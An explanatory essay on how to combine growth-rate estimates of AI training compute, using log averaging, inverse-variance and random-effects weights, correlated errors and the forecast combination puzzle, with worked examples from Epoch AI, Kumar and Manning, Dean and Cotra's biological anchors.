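1. How did the source get its compute figures? Reported totals and operation counts deserve the most trust, then hardware estimates, then benchmark scores.
2. Which stages of training does it count, and does it count the same ones for old and new models?
3. How many of the largest recent models have no figure, and which labs made them?
4. When do the data end, and how much have the latest months changed in past revisions?
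5. Do several important figures depend on one guess, as Grok 4's does on Grok 3's?
6. Has anyone reached a similar growth rate by another method, using different inputs?
7. Who collected the data? Dror Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, offers a chart that could pass for a separate estimate, but it plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's own figures. Its agreement with Epoch AI's trend is no extra evidence, so the two shouldn't get separate full weights when a forecaster combines estimates.

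## Combining estimates by formula

The usual formulas for combining growth rates are all weighted averages:

combined estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here yᵢ is one of the estimates and wᵢ is its weight. The formulas differ in how they set the weights, and the more elaborate ones need more information or stronger assumptions. Depending on the formula, four of the growth rates that Epoch AI calculated in 2024 combine to between 4.6× and 5.3×/year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 1.8 over four years. Those four rates were 4.1×/year for notable models, 4.2× for recent frontier models, 9.5× for notable language models and 5.0× for recent top language models.

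### Averaging logarithms

If one estimate is 2×/year and another is 8×/year, averaging the two factors gives 5×/year. Averaging the doubling times (12 months and 4 months) gives 8 months, or 2.8×/year. Averaging the logarithms (0.30 and 0.90 OOM/year) gives 0.60, or 4×/year. Only the last answer fits the way growth compounds, since a year at 2× followed by a year at 8× gives 16-fold growth, the same as two years at 4×.

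Sampling error in the slope is also roughly symmetric in OOM/year, because analysts fit the slope to the logarithm of compute. The interval for notable language models, 7.4× to 12.2×, extends a factor of 1.28 either side of 9.5×. The interval for recent top language models (3.1× to 7.3× around 5.0×) is less symmetric, but close enough for the formulas below.

So yᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor, and the forecaster converts back to a factor at the end.

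### Equal weights

The simplest rule gives each of k estimates the weight 1/k. For the four growth rates, the average base-10 logarithm is 0.728, which converts to 5.3×/year. Averaging the growth rates directly gives 5.7×/year.

Equal weighting comes with a small guarantee. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates around their average

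so the average is always at least as good as an estimate picked at random, and it improves on a random pick by more when the estimates are spread out. It may still be worse than the best single estimate. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, tried this on their own students' forecasts. The class average beat 68% of the students on a single question and 92% of them over five questions.

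The guarantee holds even if every estimate is biased, but averaging helps most when the errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, points out that this is rare because forecasters tend to use similar methods on overlapping data.

One extreme estimate can also shift the average a lot. A trimmed mean protects against this by dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging. Here that leaves 4.2× and 5.0×, which average to 4.6×.

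### Inverse-variance weights

If some estimates are more precise than others, it seems wasteful to count them equally. Suppose that all of them measure the same growth rate without bias, that their errors are independent, and that estimate i has standard error σᵢ. The variance of the weighted average is then

Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

At the best set of weights, moving a sliver of weight from one estimate to another can't reduce this sum. That requires wᵢσᵢ² to be the same for every estimate, so

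wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σⱼ²)

standard error of the combined estimate = 1 / √Σ(1/σⱼ²)

An estimate with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight.

The table applies this to the four growth rates, treating all the intervals as 90% intervals. Each standard error is the width of its interval in logarithms divided by 3.29.

| Series | Growth (90% interval) | log₁₀ | Standard error | 1/σ² | Weight |
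|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 0.613 | 0.0287 | 1,211 | 57% |
| Recent frontier models | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 0.623 | 0.0407 | 604 | 28% |
| Notable language models | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 0.978 | 0.0660 | 230 | 11% |
| Recent top language models | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 0.699 | 0.1131 | 78 | 3.7% |

The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.658, which corresponds to growth of 4.55× per year. The combined standard error is 1/√2,123 = 0.0217, which gives a 90% interval of 4.2× to 4.9×. Epoch AI's unrounded slopes give almost the same result, 4.6× with an interval of 4.2× to 5.0×.

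If the interval for recent top language models is really an 80% interval, that series' weight falls to 2.3%, but the combined estimate stays at 4.55×.

The formula weights estimates by their precision, regardless of their relevance to the forecast. For a forecast of the largest language-model training run of 2028, the last row is the closest match, but it gets less than 4% of the weight. The trend for notable models gets 57% because the database holds hundreds of them spread over fourteen years. Adding a few hundred obscure models from the 2010s would increase that weight further without making the trend a better guide to 2028.

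The interval is also too narrow. It is narrower than the interval for any of the four estimates, even though one estimate is more than twice as high as two of the others. The formula for the combined standard error uses only the individual standard errors, so disagreement between the estimates does not widen the interval. If the estimate for notable language models had been 20×/year with the same standard error, the combined estimate would have been higher, but its interval would have been just as narrow on the log scale.

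### Correlated errors

Estimates based on the same models tend to be wrong in the same direction. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is worth. If k estimates have the same standard error σ and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, their average has variance

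σ² · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Eight estimates correlated at 0.7 are equivalent to 8/5.9, or about 1.4, independent estimates. The standard error of their average is only 14% smaller than that of a single estimate. Adding more estimates of the same kind barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.43 here.

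A correlation of 0.7 is not unusually high. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected correlations between experts from earlier studies, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that averaging many forecasters in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters reduces squared error only to about 80% of a single forecaster's for growth and about 60% for inflation. Under the equal-correlation model, which fits their data almost perfectly, these limits equal the correlations between forecasters, about 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation. The survey's roughly 40 forecasters are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones for growth and 1.6 for inflation.

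For compute trends, overlap between the samples gives a rough value for ρ. If two fits cover the same dates with similar scatter, and share m models out of n₁ and n₂, then

ρ ≈ m / √(n₁n₂)

Two samples of 20 models that share 14 of them have a correlation of about 0.7. A more careful forecaster could resample the whole database, refit every series to each resample, and measure how closely the slopes correlate. Epoch AI published its code, so this is feasible. Resampling would still not reveal errors that affect many models at once, such as overestimating utilisation for all the recent ones.

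Correlated errors make the pooled estimate less precise than it appears. If the errors of all four estimates are correlated at 0.7, the standard error of the inverse-variance average is 0.035 instead of 0.022, and the interval widens to 4.0–5.2×. The average is then less precise than the notable-models estimate alone, which has a standard error of 0.029.

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, showed how to allow for correlation in the weights themselves. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and argued against throwing away the worse one, since it nearly always holds some useful independent information. For two unbiased estimates, the weight on the first that minimises the variance is

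w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second gets the rest. For more than two, the weights are proportional to S⁻¹1, where S is the table of variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. With no correlation this reduces to inverse-variance weighting. If every estimate has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, it reduces to equal weights.

The formula can give strange results between those two cases. The table combines the estimates for recent frontier models (4.2×, standard error 0.041) and recent top language models (5.0×, standard error 0.113).

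| Correlation | Weight on frontier models | Weight on top language models | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | 4.3× |
| 0.36 | 100% | 0% | 4.2× |
| 0.7 | 120% | −20% | 4.1× |

In the last row, the combined estimate is below both of the estimates that went into it. If the two estimates' errors are correlated and the second error is usually much larger, a second estimate above the first suggests that the shared error pushed both up, so the true value is probably below both. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) gives the general condition: one of the two weights is negative when the correlation between the errors exceeds the smaller standard error divided by the larger, which is 0.36 here.

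The inference is sound only if both series have the same true growth rate. The top language models might have grown faster, in which case the gap between 4.2× and 5.0× carries no information about any shared error. A forecaster who isn't sure the true rates are the same should not accept negative weights.

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, find inverse-variance weights a little too aggressive in practice because most errors are dependent, and they prefer weights closer to 1/σ. Weighting the four growth rates by 1/σ would give 4.9×/year. They are not confident about this adjustment, and note that under some assumptions, such as those in the example above, dependence means the precise estimates should get even more weight.

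### Random-effects weights

Medical researchers who pool clinical trials have a similar problem, since a treatment may really work better in some trials than in others. The random-effects model allows for this by assuming that each study has its own true value, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². This τ² is the between-estimate variance, and it goes into every weight:

wᵢ ∝ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

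When τ² is zero, these are inverse-variance weights. When it is very large, the sampling errors hardly matter and the weights become nearly equal.

The most widely used way of estimating τ² comes from DerSimonian and Laird. It compares the actual disagreement between the estimates with what sampling error alone would produce. Writing aᵢ for 1/σᵢ² and ȳ for the inverse-variance average,

Q = Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

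τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σaᵢ − Σaᵢ²/Σaᵢ), or zero if this is negative

If all the estimates shared one true value, Q would average k − 1, which is 3 for four estimates. The calculation for the four growth rates follows.

1. The contributions to Q are 2.5 for notable models, 0.7 for recent frontier models, 23.4 for notable language models and 0.1 for recent top language models, so Q = 26.8.
2. The denominator is 2,123 − 890 = 1,233.
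3. τ² = (26.8 − 3) / 1,233 = 0.0193, so τ is 0.139 OOM/year, or a factor of 1.38 in yearly growth.
4. Adding 0.0193 to each squared standard error gives 0.0201, 0.0210, 0.0237 and 0.0321. The inverses of these add up to 171.
5. The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.722, or 5.3×/year. Its standard error is 1/√171 = 0.077, which gives a 90% interval of 3.9× to 7.0×.

The table compares the weights under each method.

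| Method | Notable | Recent frontier | Notable language | Recent top language | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.3× |
| 1/σ | 42% | 29% | 18% | 11% | 4.9× |
| 1/σ² | 57% | 28% | 11% | 4% | 4.6× |
| Random effects | 29% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 5.3× |

The wider interval is an improvement, since four series that disagree this much don't justify a range as narrow as 4.2× to 4.9×. The higher central estimate is harder to defend. It rose because notable language models, which caused most of the disagreement, now have 25% of the weight instead of 11%. Without that series, Q for the other three is 0.6, less than the 2 expected by chance, so τ² is zero and the combined estimate is 4.2×, with an interval of 3.8× to 4.5×. All of the between-estimate variance therefore comes from notable language models, whose fast growth probably reflects catching up with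 the frontier. Random effects are meant for differences that nobody can explain in advance, so a forecaster who can explain one should correct the series or leave it out.

The model's assumptions don't fit compute trends very well either. *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis* says the true values should be independent draws from a single distribution, but Epoch AI didn't choose its series at random, and the series share many models. Four estimates are also very few for measuring a variance. For small or very mixed samples, *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* recommends alternatives including the Paule–Mandel method, which adjusts τ² until the weighted disagreement, recalculated with τ² in the weights, equals k − 1. Here this method raises τ to 0.16 and again gives 5.3×, with an interval of 3.8× to 7.3×. Changing the estimator makes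 much less difference than leaving out notable language models.

The 5.3× figure estimates the average growth rate across all the kinds of series that might have been in the sample, and 3.9–7.0× is the uncertainty in that average. Any one further series would vary more, with a standard deviation of √(0.077² + 0.139²) = 0.159, or a 90% range of about 2.9× to 9.6×.

Forecasters usually want the growth rate of one particular series, and the same model can supply it. It pulls the series' own estimate part of the way towards the average, giving its own figure a weight of

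τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)

For recent top language models, this is 0.0193 / 0.0321, or 60%. The result is 5.1×/year, close to the original 5.0×. For forecasting top language models, this is a better use of random effects than the pooled average.

### The forecast combination puzzle

A simple average of forecasts is often more accurate than a weighted average that uses more information, even though in theory the extra information should help. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name Stock and Watson coined in 2004.

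Wang and colleagues' review gives many examples. In the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 data series, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data, competing against much more sophisticated methods. For economic growth and unemployment, few of the many weighting schemes researchers tried beat the simple average. Graefe reanalysed a study that had promoted a Bayesian weighting method for US presidential elections and found that the method's error was 31% higher than the simple average's.

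The most common explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the optimal weights from past errors, and estimate them badly. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supported this with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. It also endorsed the common advice to ignore the correlations between errors when estimating weights.

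Claeskens and colleagues put the argument into algebra. Most derivations of optimal weights treat them as fixed numbers, but estimated weights are random. If the weight w is independent of the two forecasts y₁ and y₂, the variance of the combination rises by

var(w) · var(y₁ − y₂)

If the weight is correlated with the forecasts, as it usually is when both come from the same data, the combination can be biased even though neither forecast is.

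Small errors in estimated weights can cancel their advantage over equal weights. Suppose two independent forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5. The optimal weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% higher. Estimating the weights adds 2.5 · var(w) to the optimal variance, where w is the estimated weight on the first forecast, so the advantage disappears once the standard error of w reaches 0.1. Reaching that level takes about 23 past forecasts from each source. With fewer, the simple average is expected to be more accurate.

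Other explanations don't depend on estimation error. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites a result by Elliott and Liao that, for realistic patterns of error, optimal weights may offer little gain even when the forecaster knows them exactly. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) showed that averaging can beat estimated weights when the process being forecast shifts, because weights learned before the shift may be wrong after it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) found that the usual statistical tests can hardly distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because errors in the underlying models obscure the effect of the weights.

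*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) is more sceptical of the simple average. Qian and colleagues suspect some publication bias, since researchers have little reason to report cases where the simple average does badly. They also argue that it looks robust partly because researchers usually remove poor forecasts before averaging. In the paper's simulations, adding poor or redundant forecasts could change its performance substantially.

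One of their examples has two candidate models, a correct one and one that ignores the only useful variable. The simple average of the two remains less accurate than the correct model, however much data accumulate. If the useful variable accounts for as much variation as the random noise does, the average's expected squared error is 25% higher than the correct model's. In such a case, the right aim is to find the best candidate and rely on it.

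Equal weights sometimes do worse than other methods outside simulations. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined forecasts of the season's first hard freeze and found that equal weights did worse than most of the other methods.

### What carries over to compute trends

The puzzle is mostly about weights learned from a record of past forecasts, which forecasters of AI compute don't have. The inverse-variance weights above came from the standard errors of fitted slopes, which analysts can estimate fairly well from a single dataset. Those weights are poor because a small standard error doesn't show that a series matches the target, and a longer record would not fix that.

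The four growth rates also differ from the forecasts in the studies behind the puzzle. Each of those studies combined forecasts of a single quantity, such as next year's inflation, usually made by professionals or carefully chosen forecasting models. The growth rates describe four different sets of AI models. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't make the growth rate of notable language models since 2017 an estimate of growth at the frontier.

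An equally weighted average also depends on how many versions of each estimate are on the list. The four growth rates average 5.3×, but the average is 4.4× without notable language models and 5.5× across all eight rows of the 2024 study. If Epoch AI had published twenty overlapping series, a forecaster who counted each one equally with a single independent study would have given the database twenty times the weight of that study.

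Some of the lessons do apply here, mainly the warnings against complexity. Economists with decades of data struggle to estimate correlations well enough to use them in weights, so a forecaster with a handful of overlapping trends should not try. It is safer to use a rough correlation to widen the interval, or to merge near-duplicates into one estimate before weighting. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods have proved robust in such settings. Hendry and Clements's argument about shifts also applies, because the frontier trend slowed around 2018. Wang and colleagues recommend the simple average both for short histories and for structural change.

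Equal weights are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimates already judged relevant. For the largest training run, those were the estimates for recent frontier models and recent top language models, and their equal-weight average is 4.6×/year. Inverse-variance weighting of all four series gave the same figure, but largely by luck, because the fast growth of notable language models offset the heavy weight on slower series.

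To depart from equal weights for a good reason, a forecaster can give each estimate its own allowance for mismatch:

wᵢ ∝ 1 / (σᵢ² + τᵢ²)

Here τᵢ is the typical distance, in OOM/year, between the growth rate that estimate i measures and the one being forecast. A precise estimate of the wrong series has a small σᵢ but a large τᵢ, so it gets little weight. The trend-line fit gives σᵢ, but the forecaster has to set τᵢ by judgement.

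## Setting weights by judgement

Setting the allowance τᵢ requires judging how far an estimate's models and dates differ from the target's. Published forecasts of AI compute have mostly used round-number weights, such as 1 to 3, instead of the formula. The stated reasons for these weights are usually short, which makes them easy to test.

### One part history, three parts supply

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. They needed a growth rate for compute and had two. Historical training data gave 6.3×/year. A forecast of chip supply, written for a scenario about superhuman AI called *AI 2027*, gave 3.4×/year. They gave the supply forecast three times the weight of the historical trend because of its "detailed analysis":

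0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 = 4.1×/year

A better reason to lower the historical figure was that its data run from 2017 to 2023, so the trend probably includes some of the rapid growth that brought language models up to the frontier.

The supply forecast comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*. It multiplies three yearly rates:

1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) × 1.5 (leading company's share) ≈ 3.4

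The 1.35×/year figure is Epoch AI's historical trend. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans, expecting the Rubin chip, three years after the H100, to be six times as fast but use 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of silicon, or 1.36×/year.

The 1.65 figure is based on two bottlenecks, memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. The main packaging supplier, TSMC, planned to expand 1.6×/year, and the main memory supplier, SK Hynix, expected demand to grow 1.6×. Dean guessed that both would exceed those figures by doubling their output each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The two adjustments almost cancel, so the result is close to the suppliers' figures.

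The 1.5 applies only to the leading company. Dean uses OpenAI to represent that company and forecasts that its share of the world's AI compute will rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, or nearly 1.6×/year. Elsewhere in the forecast, the share grows 1.4×/year, which would make the product 3.15×.

So 3.4×/year is the growth of one company's compute. Kumar and Manning read it as growth in compute for all AI workloads, but Dean's figure for that is 2.25×/year, the product of the first two rates. Putting 2.25 in place of 3.4 lowers the combined rate from 4.1× to 3.3×. Over four years, that cuts growth from about 290-fold to 110-fold. No split of the weights between 6.3 and 3.4 could have produced 3.3, so varying the weights would never have revealed the problem. (By luck the wrong figure landed closer, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.)

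Dean's forecast also ends a year earlier than Kumar and Manning's, at the end of 2027. Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production after that, from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year.

Detail is a weaker reason for giving the supply forecast a high weight, because a long chain of assumptions has more places to go wrong, and the 1.65 shows how much guesswork a detailed analysis can contain. A better reason is that the forecast is forward-looking and uses a different method from the trend. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) reports a study of company earnings in which averaging two judgemental forecasts cut the error by 0.6%, averaging two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%, and averaging one of each cut it by 5.2%. That supports combining the two sources, but it doesn't favour weights of 1 to 3 over 1 to 1. The two sources also overlap a little, because the 1.35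 taken from Epoch AI makes up about a quarter of the 3.4× on a logarithmic scale.

Kumar and Manning averaged the growth factors themselves. Averaging their logarithms is the correct method, and with the same weights it gives 3.97×/year, which lowers growth over four years by about 15%. This correction matters much less than using the right quantity.

### How much the weights mattered

Kumar and Manning reran their forecast with other weights, which more forecasters should do. The middle column is the growth rate each weight implies.

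| Weight on historical trend | Combined growth per year | Median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7× | 150 |
| 0.25 (their choice) | 4.1× | 165 |
| 0.5 | 4.9× | 195 |

The count rises by only 30% from the top row to the bottom, although total growth over four years differs by a factor of three. By 2028, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is far below the frontier, so faster growth mostly enlarges models that would have passed it anyway. Other inputs to the forecast changed the count more than the weights did.

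A forecaster can't rely on that reassurance for a different target. The same change of weights would have altered the forecast size of the largest training run in 2028 by the full factor of three.

Their treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. They added random noise to the combined growth rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two sources are much further apart than that. At weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the standard deviation between them is

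√(0.25 × 0.75) × (6.3 − 3.4) = 1.26

Growth of 6.3×/year is more than four standard deviations above the centre. If the noise is normal, the forecast gives growth that high a probability of less than 1 in 100,000, even though the source that reported 6.3× received a quarter of the weight.

One source is a past trend and the other is a forecast of limited supply. Averaging them would be defensible if both were noisy measurements of a single rate, because some of the noise would cancel. Giving the past trend a weight of 0.25 is closer to assigning a one-in-four chance that it continues, and if the weight is a probability, the range should include the gap between the sources.

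### Weights on scenarios

In 2022 Epoch AI projected training compute decades ahead by putting weights on possible futures. Since about 2010, compute had doubled every 6 months (4×/year). Before that it had doubled roughly every 20 months (1.5×/year), close to the pace of Moore's law, the long-run tendency of transistor counts on chips to double every couple of years. Spending on training can't outgrow the economy forever, so Epoch AI assumed that compute would eventually return to the slower trend and built three scenarios for when that would happen.

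| Scenario | Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Fast trend lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 0.05 |

The average wait is 9.3 years with these weights and 12.7 years with equal ones. If growth switched abruptly from the fast trend to the slow one, those 3.4 extra years would multiply compute after 2040 by about 26 (the geometric average over the scenarios). These weights therefore matter far more than Kumar and Manning's, but Epoch AI justifies them only as its "best-guesses". It published the code so that readers could use their own weights.

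Growth changes gradually in the projection. In each simulated future, compute grows at a continuous rate that blends the fast and slow trends:

g = g_fast^w · g_slow^(1 − w)

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / 2(R − 2022)²)

Here R is the reversion date and w is the weight on the fast trend. This weight starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards zero.

At the reversion date t = R, w is e^(−½), or 0.61, rather than the one half that Epoch AI states. The weight falls to one half only after 1.18 times the intended wait, so a 12-year reversion takes 14 years. At the intended date, compute is still growing 2.4×/year instead of 2.1×. The error has a small effect compared with the scenario weights, but it always makes the fast trend last longer than intended.

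The published results contain a larger discrepancy between 2050 and 2060. The fast trend should have almost no weight left by then, but median compute rises by 2.84 orders of magnitude, or 1.9×/year. Doubling every 20 months would add only 1.8 orders of magnitude, and the published formulas don't account for the difference. Anyone using a blended trend should check that its growth eventually settles at the intended rate.

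Epoch AI also adjusted the slow trend by hand. The data from before 2010 gave a wide interval for its growth rate, and Epoch AI thought Moore's law was too well established to be that uncertain. It therefore replaced each simulated rate with the geometric mean of that rate and the rate for a 20-month doubling time. Because the second rate is fixed, this halves the spread on a logarithmic scale.

Using outside knowledge is reasonable, and Epoch AI openly says it "artificially" increased the precision, but the size of the adjustment is hard to justify. If the 20-month figure were certain, it should have had all the weight. If it were only as reliable as the fitted rate, equal weights would be right, but the spread should have shrunk by 29% instead of 50%. Moore's law may also be of limited relevance, because it describes chips, and training compute depends on budgets as well.

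Epoch AI called the results "projections, not predictions". They show where past trends would lead, and Epoch AI didn't offer them as its overall view. A later forecaster who uses the weights of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 in a prediction would need to give new arguments for them.

### Settling a dispute input by input

Two forecasts sometimes disagree because they use different values for several inputs, and giving each forecast a single weight hides this. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) and when developers could afford it. Cotra's median date was 2050, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now considers implausible. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters"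 with strong forecasting records, about some of the same inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared their answers with Cotra's.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters (median) | Where the questions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | Bulk price against retail price |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Only Cotra counts gains specific to machine learning |
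| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | A year apart, and Cotra expects the largest run to be unreleased |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | Different end dates |
| Time for the compute needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | General AI against one image-recognition test |

In the first row, Cotra's figure is 5.4 times the tournament's. Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less than the retail price, while the tournament asked about the retail price itself. After adjusting for that and for the extra year of price falls, a real disagreement of 1.4 to 2.1 times remains. Averaging the two original figures would have mixed a wholesale price with a retail one.

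Rows two and four matter most because the compute used in the largest run grows with both spending and price-performance. Over 25 years, it grows by a factor of about a million under Cotra's doubling times and about 540 under the superforecasters'. The difference in spending growth accounts for a factor of 130 of that gap, and the difference in price-performance growth for a factor of 15. Hadshar likewise found that the doubling time of spending was the biggest single source of disagreement in the model's output. A forecaster with only one day to work on the dispute should use it to study the doubling time of spending.

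Evidence can then settle some inputs but not others. By July 2023, the most expensive known run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, which is a good reason to give little weight to their starting point for spending. Their forecast of spending growth is also somewhat less credible, because Hadshar inferred it from the 2024 and 2050 figures. Neither estimate in the last row deserves much weight, because the superforecasters were asked only about a narrow image-recognition test and Cotra reported spending very little time on that input.

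Swapping inputs one at a time may produce a forecast that nobody holds. Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2070. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then when asked directly. They probably rejected parts of the model that the tournament's questions didn't cover.

### The case against judgemental weights

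Armstrong recommends equal weights unless strong evidence supports unequal ones, because subjective weights "allow people to impose their biases". Armstrong's evidence includes a survey of sales forecasters in which 70% preferred to forecast too low and 15% too high. People who forecast AI compute can also prefer to err in one direction. A chip company may want a high number, and a regulator defending a fixed threshold may want a low one.

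Experiments also show that people combine forecasts badly even when they have no stake in the answer. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, simple averages of forecasts for 68 monthly data series were far more accurate than people's unsystematic combinations. Armstrong describes an experiment in which 96 firefighters, in groups of four, estimated the likelihood of various situations. All five mechanical ways of combining their answers beat the consensus the groups reached by discussion.

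One reason is that people apply weights inconsistently. In *Combining forecasts* (Fischer and Harvey, 1999), participants who were told the outcome after each round learned sensible weights, but applied them too erratically to do better than the simple average. When Fischer and Harvey removed this inconsistency statistically, the participants' combined forecasts beat the average. In two further experiments, participants saw each source's average past error, updated every round, and beat the average without that correction.

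Attachment to one's own work can also bias the weights. Harvey and Harries (2004) found that people give extra weight to their own forecasts and to other people's forecasts wrongly labelled as their own. An analyst who fitted one of the trend lines is therefore a poor choice to set its weight.

Changing an input after seeing the result is a subtler risk. The first draft of the median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the cost of the largest training cluster of 2030 at about $300 billion. The total electricity needed for all the projected models looked too high, so Epoch AI cut that cost to $200 billion. It also cut the cost in the aggressive scenario from $2 trillion to $1 trillion.

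Electricity supply is a real constraint, and Epoch AI published both the old and new numbers, so this is far from manipulating the result. But it isn't clear why the cuts stopped where they did. The aggressive scenario still needs 700 gigawatts for training, about as much as the highest outside forecast Epoch AI found for all AI use. Epoch AI also describes the $200 billion as a simple extrapolation of the historical trend, so it's hard to tell how much of the result came from the trend and how much from the check. As a further test, 13 staff members gave their own forecasts. These roughly matched the chosen scenarios, but they are weak support because the staff knew the same trends.

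### What judgement can still do

These results are strong evidence against choosing weights by feel, but equal weights involve judgement too, since someone has to decide which estimates to include. A forecaster of AI compute can also often see how the estimates differ without any record of past accuracy. For example, anyone who reads Dean's forecast closely can see that 3.4× describes one company.

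Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, advises averaging by default, but says judgemental adjustments tend to succeed when the person making them knows the field and has information that the statistics left out. It also helps to split the problem into parts, have more than one person estimate the adjustment, and keep records of how past adjustments turned out. Armstrong suggests moving weights based on past accuracy halfway towards equal weights. This also suits weights set by judgement, which usually have less evidence behind them.

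### A procedure

1. State the target and its dates, then list the candidate estimates. Merge any that share most of their data. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, draws heavily on the AI 2027 supply forecast, so the two shouldn't both get full weight.
2. Correct every mismatch whose direction and size are roughly known. Weights are for the mismatches that remain. Giving a low weight to the growth of the wrong quantity still leaves some of the error in the answer.
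3. Score each estimate's relevance and recency before calculating the combined rate. Ideally, two people do this separately, neither of whom produced the estimates.
4. Write a sentence of explanation beside each score.
5. Calculate the result, then repeat the calculation with equal weights and with each doubtful estimate removed. Publish all the answers.

The scores can be allowances in OOM/year, which go straight into the weighting formula from the previous section:

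wᵢ ∝ 1 / (σᵢ² + relevance² + recency²)

Differences between Epoch AI's series suggest how much to allow for a mismatch. Counting notable models instead of frontier models changed the growth rate since 2010 by 0.11 OOM/year. Starting the frontier series in 2018 instead of 2010 changed it by 0.10. The growth rates for notable language models and the recent top ones differed by 0.28. A forecaster could therefore allow 0.05 for a slight mismatch, 0.1 for a clear one and 0.2 for a serious one, and should correct or leave out an estimate that seems to need 0.3.

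Suppose we want to forecast how much the compute used in the largest language-model training run will grow per year between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Three estimates are worth using.

The first is the historical trend of 4.6×/year, with the rates for recent frontier models and top language models counted as a single estimate. Training runs will probably stop getting longer in May 2027, and removing their contribution of 1.4×/year from then on lowers the average over the two years to 3.5×/year.

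The second comes from OpenAI's plans. According to Epoch AI, the company expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, capacity grows 2.5×/year. If computing per watt also grows 1.4×/year, as at the largest sites, computing power grows 3.5×/year.

The third is the largest single data centre. Growth from Colossus 2 in November 2026 to the planned Hyperion site in January 2028 is about 2.2×/year.

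| Estimate | Growth after correction | σ | Relevance | Recency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 3.5× | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 47% |
| OpenAI's plans | 3.5× | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 39% |
| Largest data centre | 2.2× | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 14% |

These are the reasons for the scores. The trend measures the right quantity, but hardly any of its data come from after Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI's plans cover everything the company does with its chips, and they end a year before the target does. The data-centre plans are current, but developers can spread a run over several sites. The standard errors for the last two rows are guesses.

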